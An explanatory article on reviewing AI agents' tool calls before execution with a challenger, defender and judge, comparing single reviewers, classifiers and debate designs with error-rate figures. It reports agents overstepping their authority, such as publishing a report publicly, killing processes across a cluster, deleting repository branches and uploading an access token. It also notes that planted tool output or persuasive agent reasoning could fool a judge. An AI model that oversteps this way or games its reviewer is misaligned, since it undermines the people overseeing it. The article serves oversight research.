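# Reviewing AI agents' actions with a challenger, a defender and a judge

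## What is reviewed, and who argues and decides

Adversarial review is a safety check on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software. Before an agent's chosen step takes effect, one AI model argues against it, another argues for it, and a third model or a person decides whether it goes ahead. The arrangement resembles a trial and draws on a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than the people in charge of them. The simpler alternative, already in wide use, is to have a single reviewer read the step and decide alone.

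### Agents, tool calls and proposed actions

A language model on its own produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are functions written by a developer, such as one that searches the web or one that runs a command on a server. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that names the function and supplies its inputs. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* explains that the developer's code, not the model, runs the function and returns the output to the model. Review takes place after the model writes the request and before the code runs the function.

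An agent is a model that repeats this cycle until it decides to stop. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeJudge*, a study of agents that probe clients' computer systems for security holes, put this formally. Write u for the user's request, a₁ for the agent's first tool call and o₁ for the output of that call. Just before step k, the history is

u, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₖ₋₁, oₖ₋₁

and the proposed action is aₖ, the call that the agent issues after reading this history and that nothing has yet executed. Whoever reviews aₖ can see the whole history and the call itself. The output oₖ does not exist yet.

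In a hypothetical case, a server's disk is nearly full, and a user asks an agent to free some space. The company's retention rule allows staff to delete backups after 90 days. The agent finds a folder of backups that are all more than 90 days old. Its proposed action is a command that deletes the folder and everything in it.

### Why the timing matters

Most work on AI models as judges concerns finished material: an essay, a summary, a piece of code, or the full record of what an agent did. A grader who misjudges such material can grade it again. Caldwell and colleagues point out that judging a completed record is useful for evaluation and auditing but comes too late to prevent harm. One alternative is to let the agent work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where mistakes do no lasting damage, and inspect the result. In their field that is often impossible because the systems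 under test belong to clients and nobody can reproduce them.

Actions other than deletion can also be irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes incidents inside the company in which an automated reviewer stopped its coding agent, Claude Code. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, where nobody could have reliably taken it back. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Restarting those jobs would not have recovered the lost hours.

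A reviewer who acts before execution also has to predict what the action will do, because a delete command looks much the same whether the folder holds junk or the last good copy of a database. Caldwell and colleagues found the same difficulty in security work, where a tool call can be legitimate against one target and a violation against another. The limits there come from the user's request, not from a fixed list of forbidden commands. So the reviewer needs to know what the user asked for and what the action will affect.

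The backup case might look like a success even afterwards, because the disk has free space and the agent has finished its task. Nobody discovers the loss until someone tries to restore the data, perhaps months later.

*When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews systems in which the judge sees an agent's intermediate steps as well as its final result, so it can identify which step went wrong. This improves diagnosis, but it protects the user only if the software also delays each step until the judge has ruled on it.

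### One reviewer, or three roles

In single-reviewer approval, one model or person reads the proposed action and allows it, blocks it or escalates the decision to someone else, usually a human. Nobody argues for or against the action. Claude Code offers both human and model review. In manual mode, the user approves actions through a prompt. In auto mode, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, reads each tool call instead. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

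A single reviewer of the backup deletion would find that the user wants space, the files are old enough, and the rule permits deletion. To stop the command, the reviewer would have to think of the danger unprompted.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, suggests why a lone judge might fail. It does "four incompatible jobs at once": it gathers the facts, weighs them favourably, weighs them critically and gives a verdict. Wahi argues that because one model does all this in a single pass, it never tests the favourable reading against the critical one and settles on whichever comes more naturally. For the judges that Wahi ran on code, that was the favourable reading. Wahi proposes giving each job to a separate role. The design is for grading code, and Wahi had not tested it and makes no claims about its performance.

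In three-role review, the challenger argues that the proposed action should not go ahead. The defender argues that it is acceptable and answers the challenger. The judge reads the exchange and gives the verdict. The judge may also give a risk score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that the action should not go ahead.

In the backup case, the challenger says that the folder holds the only full backup. The newer backups are incremental. Each stores only what changed since the one before, so nobody can restore from them without the full copy. The defender replies that the user asked for space and that the retention rule allows the deletion. Both may be right about their facts. The exchange turns the vague question of whether the command is safe into one the judge can check, which is whether a full backup exists anywhere else.

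The judge can look at the file listing. If it shows a newer full backup on another disk, the objection fails and the deletion can go ahead. If it shows none, the judge has good reason to block the command or to ask the user, who may not have considered that the rule would remove the last full copy. But the listing gives only names, sizes and dates, so the judge can't tell from it whether a backup will restore or what the user would have wanted.

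Judges that investigate in this way are called *Agent-as-a-Judge*. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) formally defines such a judge as one that builds its verdict through explicit checks, such as retrieving a document or probing the state of the environment, and uses each result to choose the next check. Yu reports a comparison from the study by Zhuge and colleagues that introduced the idea. On a set of software-development tasks, a judge of this kind disagreed with the majority view of human evaluators 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for an ordinary model judge. The investigating judge also saw the agent's intermediate steps, while the ordinary judge saw only final outputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking. Both judges were grading work, not deciding whether actions should go ahead.

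Research papers use other names for these roles. *CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) uses a grader, a critic modelled on a prosecutor, and a defender. In *CourtGuard* (2026), an attacker and a defender debate safety risks, for two rounds by default. Wahi calls the defender an advocate and the judge an adjudicator, and adds an examiner who collects the facts but is not allowed to score them.

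Systems also differ in what the roles argue about. In Kumar and colleagues' system, the grader, which acts as judge, scores a summary or a dialogue reply, the critic attacks that score, the defender defends it, and the grader scores again. In three-role review, the challenger instead attacks the agent's action, whether or not the judge has formed an opinion yet.

### The two meanings of debate

Researchers use the word "debate" for two different procedures, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

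Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger systems. Given "a question or proposed action", two AI agents each commit to an answer and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether an expert's move is good but can watch two experts finish the game and count the score. In a debate, the agents likewise pursue a single line of objection and reply until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to decide, so the judge does not have to survey every consideration. The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular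 setting is an empirical question.

They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can check a solution that someone else supplies, which covers the class of problems called NP. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes optimal play, and two models merely told to disagree may fall well short of that.

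Three-role review keeps the opposing sides and the judge from debate but changes when the exchange happens. Irving and colleagues designed debate for training. An agent that acts in the world would go through one debate per action while it learned, and could afterwards act without debate. Three-role review holds the exchange when the agent is about to act, so the extra work is repeated each time.

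The assignment of sides differs too. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose what to argue for, and even let them agree. They count this as an advantage over legal argument, since no debater earns a reward for fooling the judge, although they did assign one player to lie in their own image experiment. In three-role review, the defender has to argue for whatever the agent proposes. Unless its instructions allow it to concede, it does so even when the proposal is harmful, and the judge has to recognise the flaws in an argument made only because the role required it.

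One of their conditions applies here unchanged. Debaters may show the judge evidence only if it cannot be false. For example, two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. In the backup case, the judge needs to see the file listing, because otherwise the judge has only one model's word against another's.

"Multi-agent debate" usually refers to a way of solving problems, not a way of helping a weaker overseer control a stronger system. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Kumar and colleagues describe a version by Du and colleagues in which the models repeat this for several rounds to reach a common answer. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most such systems settle on a result by majority vote, consensus or a judge. Researchers then typically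 compare that result with the known correct answer to a benchmark question.

The label is not a reliable guide, because some systems that carry it do have two opposing sides and a judge. One is a system by Liang and colleagues, which Kumar and colleagues tested against their own. Checking who decides and whether anyone is assigned to oppose is safer. An experiment in which models vote on an arithmetic problem is weak evidence about whether a judge will stop an agent from making a bad deletion.

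### Counting the errors

To test any form of review, someone must first decide whether each proposed action in a test set should have gone ahead. Caldwell and colleagues asked professional penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owners' permission, to label 4,897 tool calls. The testers marked 7.7% as violations. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

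A reviewer judged against such labels can make two kinds of error. It can allow an action it should have stopped (a missed bad action) or stop an acceptable one (a false block). An escalated action counts here as stopped, since it does not run unless a person approves it. The following counts are invented, but their share of bad actions is close to that in Caldwell and colleagues' data.

| | Bad actions | Acceptable actions | Total |
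|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stops | 60 | 40 (false blocks) | 100 |
| Reviewer allows | 20 (missed bad actions) | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

This reviewer is right about 940 of 1,000 actions, or 94%, which is only slightly better than the 92% it would score by allowing every action. When bad actions are rare, researchers therefore prefer measures that focus on them.

Precision is the share of stopped actions that really were bad: 60 / 100 = 0.60. Recall is the share of bad actions that the reviewer stopped: 60 / 80 = 0.75. F1 combines the two, and it is high only when both are:

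F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

F1 ignores the 880 acceptable actions that the reviewer correctly allowed. Macro-F1 counts them by averaging the F1 for bad actions with a second F1 that treats acceptable actions as the class to find. Here the second F1 is 0.97 and the average is 0.82. Both classes get equal weight, however rare one of them is. A plain F1 from one paper therefore can't be compared with a macro-F1 from another, and the macro-F1 will often be higher.

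The next table sets this reviewer, A, beside three others on the same 1,000 actions.

| | Missed bad actions | False blocks | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 20 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Reviewer B | 32 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Allows everything | 80 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 920 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

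If adding a challenger raises recall, the judge may have become better at recognising bad actions, or it may just be blocking more actions of every kind. Any test of a challenger therefore needs the false blocks in the bottom row to show which happened.

Reviewers A and B have the same F1 and, after rounding, the same macro-F1, but A stops 12 more bad actions than B and makes 24 more false blocks. A is the better choice whenever a missed bad action does more than twice as much harm as a false block. Caldwell and colleagues report precision and recall alongside F1 because, in their setting, a missed violation is worse than an unnecessary rejection. A missed bad action is also worse in the backup case, because it can destroy the only full copy of the data, while a false block leaves the disk full until someone steps in.

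## Choosing which actions to review, and what one reviewer achieves

Adding a challenger and a defender makes every review slower and more expensive because they require extra model calls. They are worth adding only if they improve on a single reviewer working under good conditions. How well that reviewer does depends on which actions it reviews, what it can read about them and which answers it may give.

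### Which actions go to review

Reviewing every tool call is the simplest policy, but it slows the agent down. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), a study from Apple, tested a reviewer that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. The average time rose from 1.27 to 7.87 seconds on short requests, and from 159 to 384 seconds on longer tasks of about 40 turns. Smaller reviewers are quicker. The 4-billion-parameter reviewer trained in *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) added 1.57 seconds to each step, on top of the agent's own 3.75 seconds.

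Review delays the agent, so there is little point in reviewing an action that only lists the files in a folder. Review matters most when nobody can undo the action, when it affects far more than the task requires, or when it is unclear whether the user authorised it. Anthropic graded harm in Claude Code sessions on a scale that combines the first two factors. A fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

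Whether an agent had the authority to take an action is harder to grade, because an engineer might have had good reason to do the same thing. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents went beyond what the user intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

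Developers often select actions for review by category, for example every command that writes to disk. Chen and colleagues object that this treats writing to a scratch file like wiping every user's home directory. The agent then interrupts people constantly, and they learn to approve without reading. Claude Code's rules are more specific. According to the website gu-log (2026), more than twenty default rules block actions such as destroying data, weakening security and bypassing review, with exceptions for routine work such as installing packages that the project already declares.

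A selection rule also has to handle actions that look harmless in pieces. An agent can write a script to a file in one step and run the file in the next, and the second command doesn't show what the script does. gu-log reports that Claude Code's classifier evaluates the script's contents in such a case and treats chained commands as one action.

Whatever rule selects actions for review, an action that skips review can still be bad. Measuring only the reviewed actions leaves it out of the count of missed bad actions.

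### What the reviewer can read

Caldwell and colleagues ran eight models as judges on their 4,897 labelled tool calls from security agents, giving each model five different amounts of context. With only a general policy and the proposed call, the judges caught almost nothing, with a median recall of 0.005. When they could also read the user's request, recall rose to between 0.60 and 0.94.

Beyond the request, more context did not reliably help. The table gives recall, then precision, for three of the judges.

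| What the judge reads | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General policy and proposed call | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.55 | 0.01 / 0.40 |
| The above and the user's request | 0.79 / 0.40 | 0.94 / 0.39 | 0.81 / 0.42 |
| The above and earlier tool calls | 0.87 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.43 / 0.58 |
| Full history, with the agent's reasoning | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.58 |

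Including earlier tool calls in the reviewer's prompt made GLM-5.2 better on both measures, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 miss more than half of the violations. Perhaps a run of earlier calls makes the next one look like ordinary progress, but the experiment can't confirm that. It is worth measuring recall again after adding context to a reviewer's prompt.

Where cost matters, Caldwell and colleagues recommend giving GLM-5.2 the request and the earlier calls, which costs about a third of a cent per call. Where a single violation would be unacceptable, they recommend giving Claude Opus 4.8 only the request. This set-up catches 94% of violations but stops 19% of all calls. GLM-5.2 with the full history had the highest F1 of any judge, at 0.66. Human experts averaged 0.78 when each was scored against the majority of the others. Each set-up ran only once, on tasks that the researchers had built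 to tempt agents into violations.

Security is another reason to limit what the reviewer reads. Tool outputs can contain text that an attacker planted, and an agent with bad intentions could write its reasoning to persuade the judge. Caldwell and colleagues name both dangers but did not test either, so the setups in the rows with more context may look safer than they are. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) withheld the agent's reasoning from their checker but gave it the request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full proposed call, the tool's description and notes on the tool's effects.

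The right verdict can also depend on who the user is. Chen and colleagues built pairs of cases with the same action, one with no information about the user and one with a short profile that changed the correct verdict. For example, one user might want to confirm anything irreversible, while another has already approved a routine change. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 72.5% of the cases without a profile and 56.5% of those with one. Chen and colleagues' own model, trained on such profiles, scored 88.4% and 87.0%. Some profiles were hostile and contained instructions to cross a safety boundary, so a reviewer can't simply obey the profile.

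The reviewer needs to know that the action has not run yet, which is easy to overlook. Ta and colleagues' first reviewer rejected correct tool calls as incomplete because they came with no results, causing unnecessary rounds of review in 23% of cases. Explicitly telling the reviewer that a tool call is complete without its results cut this to 8%.

### Block, ask or send back

Zhang and colleagues' checker can only allow or block an action. A block ends the agent's run, so the agent can't try another route. The checker also blocks if it crashes, times out or returns an invalid reply, which engineers call failing closed.

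The researchers built the checker for agents that use skills, which are reusable written procedures for tasks such as publishing a post or changing a server setting. Harmless skills had made agents better at ordinary tasks but also more likely to take unsafe actions when a user asked for something harmful. The next table shows the results of adding the checker to an agent with skills. A run is unsafe if the agent carried out at least one violation while working on a harmful request.

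| Benchmark | Unsafe runs, without → with checker | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with checker |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 86.7% → 44.0% | 70.3% → 67.6% |
| AgentHarm (online tools) | 30.7% → 6.9% | 79.0% → 71.9% |
| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 66.2% → 20.0% | 60.0% → 52.3% |

These are large reductions, although 44% of the harmful household requests still led to an unsafe action. The lost ordinary tasks were stopped by false blocks, including any that ended because the checker itself failed. Most of the evidence concerns users who ask for harm, so it is weaker evidence about the backup case, where the request is innocent but the agent carries it out in a harmful way.

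For such cases, Chen and colleagues add a third answer, asking the user. Under their rules, the reviewer should refuse only actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants. It should ask when an action is not harmful in itself but the record does not make clear whether the user wants it. Deleting the only full backup would be an example.

Their model gives a probability to each answer: p_E for execute, p_A for ask and p_R for refuse. If refusal is the most probable, the model refuses. Otherwise it computes

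q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the action if q is at least as high as a threshold τ, which the operator sets. Below the threshold, it asks. Suppose, as an invented example, that p_E is 0.6, p_A is 0.3 and p_R is 0.1. Then q is 0.67. Chen and colleagues found the best balance between needless and missing questions at a threshold of 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. With these probabilities, the model would ask in the password manager and go ahead in the ticketing system.

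Two rates measure the model's errors. The over-ask rate is the share of actions fit to execute that the model asked about anyway. The under-ask rate is the share of actions that called for a question but that the model executed without asking.

| | Accuracy | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry, familiar services | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same services | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
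| Safety Sentry, unfamiliar email service | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same email service | 80.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |

Safety Sentry's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 on familiar services is probably due in large part to training. Safety Sentry was trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same rules as the test, while Claude Opus 4.7 had only a prompt. On an email service that Chen and colleagues kept out of the training data, the lead shrank to under five points, and Safety Sentry asked more needless questions than Claude Opus 4.7. Two language models wrote the labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and audited the test set.

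A reviewer can send an action back with an explanation instead of stopping it. Apple's reviewer does this for up to five rounds. Ta and colleagues tested whether tool calls were correct, not whether they were safe, although the website Geeky Gadgets presented the reviewer as a safeguard against destructive commands. On customer service tasks, the success rate rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. All of that gain came from the telecom tasks, where the rate rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. Results for airline and retail tasks fell slightly.

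A reviewer that requests changes can also spoil a correct call. Ta and colleagues report that their best reviewer corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and broke 11.7% of its correct responses, which they describe as a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3 to 1. The ratio is misleading when the agent is usually right. If 100 of 1,000 calls were errors, a reviewer with those rates would fix 37 errors and break 105 correct calls. Yet the accuracy they measured went up. Elsewhere they define the two rates as shares of all test cases, which does not fit the accuracy figures either, so the ratio is poor evidence of a net benefit.

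*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) tests review by assigning it at random. The reviewer can also replace the agent's call with one of its own.

### One judge that considers both sides

Telling a single judge to look for the best argument on each side is cheaper than using a challenger and a defender. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) told four language models to identify the strongest claim that the agent had behaved dangerously, and the strongest evidence against that claim, before scoring. They compared these models with JEV, a model that answers fixed questions with scores and probabilities instead of text. JEV did not receive the instruction.

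All five judged 5,219 records of agents' past actions, so the results are evidence about auditing and only indirectly about approving actions beforehand. They scored each record from 1 to 5, and Wang and Gao counted 3 or more as unsafe. Because 3 was also the score for unresolved conflicts in the evidence, a record counted as unsafe when the judge could not decide between the two sides.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Records with a valid verdict | Median time |
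|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 77.1% | 79.2% | 77.8% | 95.5% | 1.0 s |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.9% | 64.1% | 74.1% | 94.4% | 33.3 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.6% | 75.6% | 61.0% | 99.9% | 8.3 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93.3% | 49.4% | 56.3% | 58.8% | 35.9 s |
| Qwen3-Next | 92.0% | 37.2% | 49.4% | 94.4% | 28.7 s |

Given the same instruction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised many false alarms, while the other three models raised few but missed far more of the actions they should have flagged. Wang and Gao did not run the same models without the instruction, so its effect is unknown, though that comparison would be easy to run. Tests of three-role review should also include a single judge with this prompt, because if it does as well, the separate roles add expense without improving the results.

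The missing verdicts matter for live review. On one of the four collections, GLM-5.2 returned a valid verdict for 95% of the safe records but only 72% of the unsafe ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 54% and 6%. If the same happened with proposed actions, a system that allowed actions whenever the judge failed would allow a disproportionate number of bad ones. This is a good argument for Zhang and colleagues' rule of blocking on error, at least where a false block does little harm.

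### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode uses single review in everyday work. It has two stages: a fast filter checks each call and tends to block uncertain ones, and a slower model reasons about the calls the filter flags. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives Anthropic's figures from March 2026. Together, the two stages wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

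gu-log adds the results for the filter alone, which wrongly blocked 8.5% of the real requests and missed 6.6% of the 52 oversteps. The second stage therefore removed nearly all of the false blocks, but it also released some actions that the filter had rightly caught. With only 52 examples, the 17% amounts to about nine actions, and a slightly different sample could have moved it a good deal.

In a later comparison, according to the website Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

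Anthropic also found fewer harmful actions in auto mode than under manual approval in real use. It compared sessions that its own safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and used a model to grade the harm. Those sessions may not represent ordinary use, and the company was evaluating its own product. Even so, manual approval is a weak baseline when a tired person clicks through the prompts, so a three-role review that beats it may still do no better than a good classifier.

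### When bad actions are rare

Bad actions make up a far larger share of most of these tests than of everyday work. This makes precision look higher than it would be in use, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 100 of them (1%) are bad. A single reviewer catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest.

- Bad actions stopped: 0.90 × 100 = 90
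- False blocks: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495
- Share of stopped actions that are bad: 90 / (90 + 495) = 15%

About five of every six actions this reviewer stops are acceptable, even though it sounds accurate. If 7.7% of the actions were bad, as in Caldwell and colleagues' data, the same reviewer would have a precision of 60%. In their test, GLM-5.2 had a precision of 50% when given the request and earlier calls. If its error rates stayed the same and only 1% of actions were bad, its precision would be about 11%.

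Suppose a defender argues for each of the 585 stopped actions, and the judge releases an action when the defence is convincing. The judge releases 297 of the 495 acceptable actions and 5 of the 90 bad ones.

| | Single reviewer | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Actions stopped | 585 | 283 |
| Bad actions stopped | 90 | 85 |
| False blocks | 495 | 198 |
| Missed bad actions | 10 | 15 |
| Share of stopped actions that are bad | 15% | 30% |

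The defender doubles precision and cuts the number of stopped actions a person has to read by more than half, but it also lets 50% more bad actions through. It prevents 297 false blocks and lets through 5 more bad actions, which is about 59 false blocks prevented for each additional miss. Using the defender is therefore worthwhile if a missed bad action does less than 59 times the harm of a false block. That may be true when an agent edits support tickets but far from true when it deletes backups.

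The published error rates for Claude Code's two stages suggest that a second look by a single model can also clear most false blocks, without a defender. If these rates are applied to the same 10,000 actions, the filter alone would stop about 93 bad actions and 842 acceptable ones, a precision of 10%. With the second stage, the system would stop about 83 bad actions and 40 acceptable ones, a precision of 68%. These figures are rough because the rates come from different sets of actions, one of which is very small.

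## Setting up the challenger, the defender and the judge

A second look by a single model can clear most false blocks, so a challenger and a defender must improve the review enough to justify the extra computation. Whether they do depends partly on how the developer instructs them, what they read and when they stop. The measurements behind these choices come from human groups, code review and the grading of chatbot answers, not from reviews of actions that agents are waiting to take.

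### Assigned or chosen sides

In three-role review, one model must object and another must defend, whatever each would have concluded by itself. Committees have long used a similar method called devil's advocacy, in which one member must attack the plan the group favours. Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on it in a 1990 meta-analysis. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that devil's advocacy improved group performance over expert-based approaches that involve no conflict. So did dialectical inquiry, a related method in which the opponent must also offer a rival plan.

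Those experiments compare assigned opposition with no opposition. An assigned critic does worse than a person who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth on a compensation case. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some groups another person argued for a high one, and participants heard either that he believed it or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He made the same arguments in both versions, so any difference had to come from what participants were told about him.

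*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier comparison in which the assigned critic mostly led people to reinforce the view they already held. The paper's own experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and varied whether listeners knew the critic's real opinion. Authentic dissent again worked better than assigned criticism. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

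A developer can show the judge both arguments without labels. But then the judge isn't told that the defender had to defend the action, and may treat its argument as a sincere opinion. It is probably safer to tell the judge that the defender was assigned its side, and to ask the judge to weigh only what each side can prove.

Assigned advocates may also argue badly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) summarises research in which people struggled to argue convincingly for points they did not believe, and suggests that AI agents may be a good alternative. In one experiment it cites, a language model playing devil's advocate improved groups' decisions on risk-prediction tasks, but only under certain conditions.

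Language models also have trouble keeping to an assigned side, and more trouble with one side than the other. *When Roles Fail* (2026) had models read political statements either charitably or critically. A single contradicting fact made the charitable advocate abandon its role. Facts supporting a statement did not have the same effect on the critical advocate, which kept to its role 78% of the time.

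If this carries over to actions, the defender is more likely to fail than the challenger. A defender that starts arguing against the action without saying so leaves the judge with two challengers, whose agreement looks like independent confirmation. Letting the defender openly concede individual objections avoids this without forcing it to defend a harmful action. The challenger also needs to be allowed to raise no objections, since a model that must object to everything will object to harmless commands.

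### Which models, and what each one reads

One reason to use different models for the roles is that copies of one model share blind spots. Qiu and Gill (2026) found in *Adversarial Review* that a model did no better on programming tasks after criticising its own code, and they suggest that the critic made the same mistakes as the author. A separate reviewer running on the same model didn't raise the pass rate either. But they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout, so their results can't show whether a different model would have caught more mistakes.

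Using different models for the three roles also has drawbacks. A challenger that argues much better than the defender may win cases it should lose. Some models also keep to a role better than others. In *When Roles Fail*, Mistral Large kept to the role of charitable advocate more consistently in English than Claude Sonnet did. It is sensible to start with one model in all three roles and then change the model in one role at a time, so that any change in the errors can be traced to that replacement.

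A similar question is how much of the agent's history the reviewers should share. In Google's Elephant-Goldfish plugin, a tool for reviewing software designs before an agent writes any code, the "elephant" is a long session in which a developer and a model work out the design and record their decisions. Each "goldfish" is a new session that starts without any of that conversation. According to Help Net Security's *Google open-sources the Elephant-Goldfish Model plugin*, Google's reasoning is that a reviewer who was not part of the discussion does not inherit its blind spots.

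The goldfish act as challengers and start fresh, while the elephant, which answers them, knows the whole history. The first goldfish reads the design document and explains it back to the elephant. If it gets the plan wrong, the document is ambiguous and goes back for more work. Several more goldfish then look for edge cases, hidden dependencies and gaps in the logic, and the elephant has to resolve their objections. A last goldfish decides whether to go ahead, based on whether the document names its file paths, data structures and functions clearly enough.

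Google says thousands of its employees use the plugin every day, so it is a good example of adversarial review in regular use. The number of users isn't evidence of how many bad designs it stops, though. The plugin doesn't look for security flaws unless a team adds a reviewer for them. Google Research's *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering* (2026) describes the method, in which a person makes the final judgment.

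A reviewer that starts with fresh context should still get the facts it needs. It can do without the agent's reasoning, but Caldwell and colleagues' results showed that it needs the user's request. Qiu and Gill's written instructions give both reviewing roles the same code changes, project documents and related files in every round. Otherwise one side can lose an argument only because it lacked a file.

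The judge should be kept separate from the debate. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), the judge writes no arguments, holds no position of its own and cannot see which persona made a claim. It scores the challenger and the defender separately for logic and ethics, then combines the scores using weights fixed beforehand. The paper's reason for separating the roles is that models that both argue and evaluate tend to agree too early.

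### Who speaks first

Either the challenger or the defender can go first. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) describes a system for grading essays in which the advocate goes first and may mention only strengths. The skeptic reads the essay and the advocate's argument, then replies with weaknesses. Neither may suggest a score.

For proposed actions, there is a good case for the reverse order, with the challenger opening. The agent has already made the case for the action by proposing it, and a defender who opens has no objection to answer, so it can only repeat that the user asked for the action. The drawback of having the challenger open is that the defender gets the last word, which may lead the judge to approve more bad actions. A short final reply from the challenger, limited to new evidence, would offset this.

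Both sides can also write their openings at the same time without seeing each other's. This saves time and keeps the first opinions independent, but the two sides may discuss different things. Running a sample of cases in both orders would show how much the choice matters for a particular judge.

### How many rounds, and when to stop

The closest tested match to three-role review is a system for grading chatbot answers. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, built it to detect successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. It works in stages:

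1. A screening step marks obvious refusals as safe, with no debate.
2. A model picks the five safety aspects most relevant to the case, and another step strips meaningless text from the answer.
3. The critic argues that the answer is unsafe under those aspects and proposes a risk level.
4. The defender challenges the critic's reading, offers context or counter-evidence, and gives its own risk level.
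5. After up to three rounds, the judge reads the exchange and scores the answer from 1 (safe) to 10 (direct, detailed help with something harmful).

The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels on 11,100 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters and has the same scale as the Fleiss' kappa used for the penetration testers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, a small model that played all the roles, and for GPT-4o judging alone.

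| Judge | Rounds of debate | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |
| GPT-4o | none | 0.759 | $9.03 |

The first round accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. Two more rounds add a little, and after that agreement slips slightly, which Lin and colleagues attribute to noise and accumulating errors. The differences between two and five rounds are small and are reported without margins of error, so they don't establish three as the best number. Experiments on other kinds of debate also found that rebuttals add little. One exchange is a reasonable default for a first version.

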